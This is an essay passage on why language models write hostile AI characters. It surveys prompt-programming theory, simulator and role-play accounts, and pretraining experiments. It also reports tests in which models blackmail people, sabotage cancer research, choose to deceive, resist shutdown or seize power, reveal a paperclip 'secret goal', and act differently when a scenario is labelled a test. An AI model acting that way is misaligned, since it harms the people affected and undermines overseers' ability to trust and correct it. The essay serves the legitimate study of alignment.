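*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021), a guide to getting useful work out of GPT-3, gave an early account of the mechanism. Reynolds and McDonell argued that because GPT-3 approximates how humans write, a user should look for a prompt that a human writer would continue in the way she wants. One of their techniques, the "memetic proxy", was to name a familiar character or situation instead of giving instructions. A user could put a moral question to Gandhi or Ayn Rand, and the name would bring views and assumptions that might take paragraphs to describe. If she wanted GPT-3 to explain things thoroughly and correct her mistakes, she could stage a lesson between a teacher and a student. If she simply asked for corrections, GPT-3 might write a comedy in which the speaker finds fault with everything she says.

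They measured something similar on a translation task, using two smaller versions of GPT-3 and a standard score that compares the output with a reference translation. A bare prompt that named the two languages scored 23.5 on the smaller version and 33.3 on the larger. A prompt that introduced a "masterful French translator" scored 26.5 and 32.9. The character helped the smaller model and made almost no difference to the larger one, which is weak evidence that characters have much effect, although translating a sentence leaves much less room for personality than an interview does.

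The label "AI" works as a proxy in Reynolds and McDonell's sense, whether or not the user intends one, although they did not discuss AI characters. Much has been written about such characters, and a good part of it is about machines that despise or kill people.

A good part of it is also about machines that help people, and most of the AI characters in the interviews were polite. Reynolds and McDonell warned users not to imagine a single author behind the text, because GPT-3's probabilities cover the ways that *any* person might continue a prompt. The bare label fits many kinds of speaker, and the rest of the prompt narrows them down. If k stands for a kind of speaker, then

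P(menacing reply) = Σ_k P(k | prompt) × P(menacing reply | k)

The first factor is the probability, given the prompt, that the speaker is of kind k, and the second is how often such a speaker says something menacing. GPT-3 did not contain a list of speakers, but a good predictor would behave roughly as if it did.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI character has a 95% chance of being an obliging machine, which is menacing in 0.5% of replies, and a 5% chance of being a film villain, which is menacing in 40%. The chance of a menacing first reply is about 2.5%, mostly because of the villain. After such a reply, the chance that the character is a villain rises from 5% to about 81%, because a villain fits the text far better than an obliging machine does. The next reply then has about a 32% chance of being menacing too.

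A question can have the same effect. If "What are you hiding?" turns up ten times as often in villains' scenes as in other machines' scenes, asking it raises the villain's share to about 34% and the chance of a menacing reply to about 14%, before the AI character has said anything. Plaue and Morgan's prompt for e-flux was a question of this kind. Thompson's "nice bot" would have lowered the villain's share.

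### Simulators and role play

In September 2022 the pseudonymous writer Janus offered a more general theory, proposing that GPT be called a "simulator". People who thought about advanced AI had mostly imagined an agent, a system with a goal that explains what it does, and Janus argued that this picture fits GPT badly. Janus compared GPT to the laws of physics, which govern the movements of both saints and murderers but are not themselves murderous. Similarly, a model trained only to predict text can write characters with any goals, and its training gives it no reason to favour their success. Ambitious villains in fiction often fail through overconfidence, so a good predictor may write a villain's downfall as readily as his plans.

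David Chalmers had made a similar point two years earlier in the Daily Nous symposium, where he compared GPT-3 to a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds, developed the distinction for chatbots. It calls the base model, together with the sampling and the user interface, the simulator, and the characters this produces "simulacra". The simulator is more powerful than any one character because it can produce them all, but it is also weaker because it has no aims to pursue, while a character can play the part of somebody who does. By then users had coaxed many chatbots into threats and abuse. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds took this to show that a model trained on all of human behaviour, good and bad, can support disagreeable characters. They thought that with a chatbot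 "it is role-play all the way down", so the abuse did not expose a true self hidden behind good manners.

Both accounts can explain Janelle Shane's squirrel, but they are ways of describing a model, and neither included an experiment on whether hostile text about AI makes a model's AI characters more hostile. Testing that requires training the same model several times on different text, which is expensive even for a model one twenty-fifth the size of GPT-3.

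### Training on different text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues did this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each of which took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end AI chips. Every model trained on 550 billion tokens, mostly web text, and the researchers varied only the material related to AI. One model received ordinary text. For another, they used lists of terms to remove discussion of AI and negative mentions of intelligent non-human characters such as HAL 9000. This removed about 9% of the documents, which they replaced by repeating other text. The other two models received the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, including news stories, lectures and science fiction, in which an AI faced a serious choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

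The researchers then presented each model as an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. One action was "misaligned", meaning that the AI would deceive people, resist being shut down or seize power. Some scenarios came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents covered the same situations. Others came from a textbook, and no synthetic documents matched them.

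| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary, with AI material filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The gap between the top two rows is most relevant to GPT-3, because these are base models and the ordinary text is the sort GPT-3 learned from. As the explanation predicts, a model trained on what people normally write about AI made worse choices when it spoke as an AI.

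A model that ignored the scenarios and picked at random would make the misaligned choice half the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. The extra documents about bad AIs removed a slight preference for good behaviour without creating a clear one for bad behaviour. They did so only in the situations they described, since the textbook figure did not move. Stories about good AIs had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook scenarios. The filter removed neutral and friendly discussion of AI as well as hostile portrayals, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of science fiction from that of safety research or news. Tice and colleagues did only one training run for each kind of text, so a six-point difference is hard to trust.

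The researchers then trained all four models as assistants in the same way. When prompted to be helpful and harmless, the model trained on text about good AIs made misaligned choices 9% of the time on the article scenarios, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on text about bad AIs now also did better than the ordinary one, possibly because further training can more easily correct behaviour that a model already represents clearly.

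OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a larger and more modern system. Researchers took a model that had finished its initial training on text and was the size of o4-mini, one of the company's smaller reasoning models. They trained one copy on 230,000 of the documents about good AIs, another on the same number about bad AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason through mathematics and coding problems, with no safety training.

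On the two-choice scenarios, the copies ranked in the expected order, but their scores were closer together than before. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on text about good AIs and the one trained on text about bad AIs behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on bad AIs did better than the one trained on good AIs on one test of concern for human well-being, but worse on a blackmail test. When the models acted as agents, carrying out tasks with some independence, the average scores of the three did not differ significantly.

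OpenAI suggested that the documents may have made the subject of AI misbehaviour more prominent in the model, regardless of how the stories ended. Its results are a reason not to blame science fiction for whatever a present-day agent does. They are weaker evidence about GPT-3, which never went through the later training that seems to have removed the effect.

### Paperclips and blackmail

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has made the strongest case that old stories about AI still affect modern assistants. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns to write many characters and that further training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. It credits Janus, Shanahan and others with earlier versions of the idea. The model learns early that the Assistant is an AI, so it draws on AIs it has read about, some of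 which, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, are bad role models.

The best example from Marks and colleagues resembles the e-flux prompt. They began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". A machine that destroys the world to make paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and they found it extremely implausible that anything in Claude's later training had rewarded a wish for paperclips. The prompt had already established that there was a secret, as "what am I hiding?" did for Plaue and Morgan, and the model filled it in with a well-known one. This is a single completion, with no count of other answers, but they also report that assistants early in their training sometimes express a desire to take over the world to make paperclips.

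An experiment by Berglund and colleagues tested whether a model can learn to behave like a character from descriptions alone. The researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German, with no examples of Pangolin doing so. When they told the model to answer as Pangolin, it answered in German. A model could presumably learn to play a hostile AI from descriptions in the same way.

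*Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, June 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of models from several companies. The researchers placed each model in a fictional situation that threatened its goals or its existence, and some models resorted to blackmail in nearly every run.

A year later, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to explain this behaviour in *Teaching Claude Why*. They considered whether the later training had accidentally rewarded it, but decided that the main cause was a gap in that training. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while in the test it acted through software tools. With little training for that situation, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as such stories usually go. They thought it had "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction.

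As a remedy, they trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on invented stories about AIs who behave admirably. Few if any of the stories were about blackmail, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19% in one such experiment.

That is a large improvement, but it does not show what caused the bad behaviour, because good examples may improve a model's behaviour whatever the cause. To show that science fiction was responsible, the researchers would have had to train a model on the same text without the science fiction, and nobody seems to have done that.

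Anthropic was less guarded in public, writing on X that it traced the blackmail back to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation", according to Euronews (2026). That sentence does not mention the gap in Anthropic's own safety training, which Kutasov and colleagues had made central to their explanation.

### What a hostile line reveals

GPT-3's opinions changed with the speaker's name. This is evidence against some people's view that the hostile lines showed what the model is really like, because a disposition separate from its characters should appear whichever one is speaking. It doesn't quite rule that view out, since a hidden preference might show only in small ways.

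Marks and colleagues tested whether a model's preferences can affect text outside the Assistant's own lines. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user promises to flip a coin. Heads meant that Claude would work out a dice probability, and tails meant that it would write a program to poison a city's water supply. The model had to continue the user's message by writing how the coin landed. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants, the trained model kept favouring the outcome that led to the task it preferred, while the base model it came from typically gave each side about 50%. The preference therefore did affect the user's lines, but only after the training that made the model an assistant. The test covered one recent base model and one sort of preference, but it is the most direct evidence available, and it suggests that a model like GPT-3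 had no settled wishes to reveal.

The question is more open for trained assistants. Researchers sometimes compare the model to a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, that wears the friendly Assistant as a mask, or to an operating system that runs the character and has no purposes of its own. Marks and colleagues are unsure where the truth lies between these extremes. They do think the strongest versions of the shoggoth view have trouble explaining how models behave outside a chat. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem about cats without the usual formatting, it continued the text as a fragment of a computer file, much as GPT-3 might have done in 2020.

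GPT-3's hostile lines were more or less mimicry, but that doesn't make them uninformative. A completion is a sample from the model's probabilities, which depend on its training text, as the fall from 45% to 31% shows. Tice and colleagues use the term "alignment prior" for the mix of good and bad behaviour that a base model draws on when it plays a given character. A large, unselected set of GPT-3's AI characters would have been decent evidence about that mix, but the published quotations are poor evidence, mainly because people chose them.

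The third view is that the villain is only a role but is still a cause for concern. Shanahan and his co-authors pointed out that once a chatbot can affect the world, through its user or tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent and being one "starts to look a little moot". Someone who receives a blackmail letter is little better off for learning that the language model that wrote it was playing a character. This seems right, and it explains why the same kind of text deserves more concern now than it did in 2020. The e-flux speaker claimed to know everyone's fears, but GPT-3 could only add words to a text box, whereas a model in the blackmail tests could read and send emails.

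Anthropic reported that the model misbehaved more when its output described the situation as real than when it described the situation as a test. This seems to count against treating those tests as mere storytelling, since a model playing a villain might be expected to misbehave more when the situation is labelled a test. But the description was also part of the text, and characters in thrillers generally believe that the danger is real. A model could also have learned to behave well whenever it recognised a test. As of mid-2025, Anthropic had seen no such misbehaviour outside its simulations.

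### The comparison nobody has run

Findings about these later systems can be applied to GPT-3 only with caution, and vice versa. GPT-3, unlike a modern assistant, had no default character for a prompt to override, and the coin test suggests that training a model as an assistant can create preferences that were not there before. The training text has also changed. What GPT-3 was trained on about AI was mainly speculation, but newer models are also trained on text about real chatbots, which Marks and colleagues say appears to influence the characters they play. The op-ed about destroying humankind and the articles quoting it have been on the web since 2020, and may well have ended up in the training text of later models.

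No published experiment seems to have given a base model the same questions under the label "AI:" and under a human name, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, though one would cost little to run. The closest is a test by Kutasov and colleagues, in which Claude Sonnet 4 had the opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude, though the rate under its own name was still quite high. The name clearly affected the model's behaviour, but every name in the test belonged to an AI, and the model had already been through safety training.

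Without a human speaker for comparison, it is easy to overestimate how much hostile machines influenced the character. People have written a great deal of contempt for humanity under their own names, and GPT-3's training data included plenty of it. Sabeti's columnist, who calls the brain the worst computer in the known universe, might have been nearly as rude under a human byline.
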